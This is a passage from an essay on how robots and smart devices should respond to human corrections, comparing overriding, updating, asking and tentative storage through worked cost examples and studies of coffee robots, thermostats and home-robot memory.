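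Answers aren't always reliable. Yang and Newman doubt that people can always tell, when they act, whether they are making an exception. If the robot acts on every answer and one in ten is wrong, the value of asking falls by a tenth of the two defaults' combined cost, from 2.8 to about 2.2 in the first case and from 3 to about 0.5 with the plates. A casual yes is therefore a poor reason to generalize when a wrong generalization is dangerous.

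A good answer can also be worth more than this, because it may cover tasks the robot didn't ask about. In *Robot Behavior Personalization from Sparse User Feedback* (2024), one person confirmed that a household robot should pour oil into the pan, "same" as the other cooking tasks, because they disliked cooking. Another wanted it to water the plants on weekdays but only remind them to do it at weekends. The robot could not have learned from a push when or to which tasks these preferences applied.

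A question is more of a burden when the person has already answered it. *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) lists such repeated questions as an error of conversational assistants, along with the opposite error of acting on a preference that the user has since changed. CRAFT penalized its robot equally for every question, but a question interrupts more during a 15-second trip than after the cup is on the table.

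### When the assumptions fail

The comparison assumes that the person notices a wrong generalization the first time it happens. If they notice only the third time, updating costs 0.7 × (3 × 3 + 1) = 7 in the first case, against 3 for overriding. *Signal or 'Noise'* (2026), a study of a coffee-making robot outside the laboratory, offers mixed evidence on whether people notice. Among people who used the robot more than once, about 43 per cent stopped paying attention, for instance by walking away or looking at their phones. The same share noticed when an earlier error didn't recur ("oh it worked this time"). The percentages are all multiples of a seventh, so there may have been as few as seven repeat users.

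People notice a system's learning less easily than a dropped capsule. In Nest's trial, 36 per cent of people who still had the old algorithm said they preferred the new one, compared with 46 per cent of those who had the new one.

The comparison also counts only one error per correction, but errors can add up. In *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior*, the baseline systems got worse over a series of five spoken corrections as they accumulated unnecessary features.

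#### Undoing a wrong update

A robot with explicit weights can undo a correction by restoring the old weights, provided that it kept them and nobody has corrected it since. The participants in Losey and colleagues' studies had to push the robot again instead, so undoing a correction took at least as much effort as making it. One thermostat owner deleted all the temporary changes his device had stored, and it then stopped learning. He never found out why and assumed it was his fault.

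Neural-network policies are harder to repair. *Who Taught the Robot That?* tests this in simulation. Scripted users take turns correcting a robot until the operator has to remove one of them. The simulation let the researchers rerun everything without that user and compare the result with each method of removal.

- When users had taken over control completely, retraining on everyone else's sessions in their original order came as close to the right robot as random variation in training allows. Mixing the same sessions together and training once did not, because the most recent sessions have to come last.
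- When users had only nudged the arm, with a strength of 20 to 60 per cent, no method recovered the right robot, because the other users' recorded motions still carried traces of the removed user.
- Simply carrying on without the user left a residue. One user had taught the robot to prefer a particular gap in a wall, and it used that gap 66 percentage points more often than it should have. After eight more rounds with users who all preferred the other gap, the excess was still 10 points, because the old corrections were still in the training data. Deleting them reduced it to 1 point.

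In the first coffee example, suppose that a wrong habit keeps 15 per cent of its cost on each of the nine remaining occasions, roughly the share that survived in that last test. Updating then costs 0.7 × (3 + 1 + 9 × 0.45), or about 5.6, which is more than overriding costs. The operator also has to work out which user to remove. The log of corrections was enough to identify one clearly harmful user among three in 85 to 95 per cent of runs, but for ranking six ordinary users by their influence it was no better than a count of their corrections.

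Preventing a robot from storing a wrong lesson may take less work than correcting it later. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026) found this with software agents that save users' claims in their notes. Editing the notes prevented more later failures than retracting the claim in conversation, and one strong instruction when the notes were written worked as well as two rounds of editing afterwards.

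#### Preferences that change and return

If every lasting preference reverts after five of the ten coffees, overriding costs 0.3 × 5 = 1.5. Updating costs 4, because the robot makes one wrong generalization whether the wish was passing or lasting.

Deleting old preferences after a while would limit this cost, but some of them come back. *How Should a Home Robot Update Its Memories When Human Routines Change?* (Wang and Srivastava, 2026) simulates households in which one resident falls ill for ten days, recovers, and later falls ill again. A robot looks for the resident's belongings, which move around the house when the resident stays home. It learns from what it sees, not from corrections, and nobody tells it about the illness.

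The simplest robot kept a list of every room where it had seen each object, with the most recent first. For objects that changed rooms, the share it found in the first room it tried fell by 59 percentage points when the illness began, but by only 31 when the illness returned. When the researchers deleted the robot's records from the first illness, the second fall was as large as the first. The test covered only three households, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

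Robots that relied on a language model's written notes did about as badly the second time as the first. In a larger run, 426 notes placed an object in a room where it had moved during the illness. Most gave a time of day or "always" as the condition, and none mentioned the illness. When the researchers told one system the cause, it correctly predicted where things would go, but in seven of eight runs a later revision of the notes dropped the cause. The visiting daughter's preferred temperature poses the same problem. The thermostat should stop using it when she leaves but keep it for her next visit, which requires a record of why the setting changed.

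### Policies between the two defaults

The comparison so far treats the decision as final, but a second correction would give the robot more evidence. Suppose someone with a lasting preference always repeats the correction on the next occasion, while someone with a passing wish repeats it one time in ten. A repeat then raises $p$ from 30 per cent to 0.3 ÷ 0.37, or 81 per cent. The robot can store the first correction as tentative, act on it only after a repeat, and drop it if the next occasion passes without one.

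This policy adds one push if the preference is lasting and $w + u$ if a passing wish happens to recur, for a total of 0.3 + 0.07 × (w + u). The table compares it with the other policies, assuming that a question counts as half a push and that one answer in ten is wrong.

| Expected cost in pushes | Ten coffees, $w = 3$ | Three coffees, $w = 3$ | Ten coffees, $w = 30$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Override | 3.0 | 0.9 | 3.0 |
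| Update | 2.8 | 2.8 | 21.7 |
| Ask | 1.1 | 0.9 | 3.0 |
| Store as tentative until repeated | 0.6 | 0.6 | 2.5 |

Tentative storage has the lowest cost in every column, but only because passing wishes seldom recur in this example. A passing wish can recur, as when a daughter stays for a week and wants the house cool every day. If the chance of a repeat is eight in ten, tentative storage costs 2.5 in the first column, hardly less than updating at once. Nest's redesigned algorithm also relied on repetition. It changed a household's nine o'clock setting from 72 to 69 degrees Fahrenheit after they had turned the dial down several times.

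Another policy is to update the objective for the current task and then let the change expire. Bajcsy and colleagues' arm used its new weight only until the end of the delivery. The person doesn't have to keep holding the cup down, and the change doesn't affect later jobs. This would also have suited both thermostat owners, if the device had counted the evening or the visit as the task. Over later coffees it has the same drawback as overriding, because the person has to repeat the correction each time.

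Letting corrections expire limits the damage from errors that nobody notices. If a wrong update goes unnoticed for all ten coffees, it costs 0.7 × 30 = 21. If the robot drops each correction after two coffees, the unnoticed error costs 4.2, and a person with a lasting preference has to correct the robot three more times, which adds 0.9. The total of 5.1 is still higher than the 3 for overriding.

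The robot can also update and show the person what it learned. In *Nonverbal Robot Feedback for Human Teachers* (2019), people taught a robot rules by example, and in some conditions the robot's signals about its understanding gave them a more accurate picture of what it knew. When the robot lacked the feature that a rule depended on, people who received this feedback gave more examples before realising that it couldn't learn the rule. *A Review of Communicating Robot Learning during Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) points out that an immediate change in motion shows the person how the robot interpreted the correction, whereas after a batch of updates they may not know which correction caused which change.

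Yang and Newman found that people rarely want to study how a device learns, so they recommend giving small explanations during activities people are already doing. The coffee robot might say "keeping it low, like yesterday" as it sets off. If the person can always cancel in time, a wrong update only has to be undone, at a cost of 0.7 × 1 = 0.7, whatever $w$ is. With the broken plates, though, updating would beat overriding only if the announcement prevented about nine errors in ten, and people who have stopped watching the robot may not be listening to it either.
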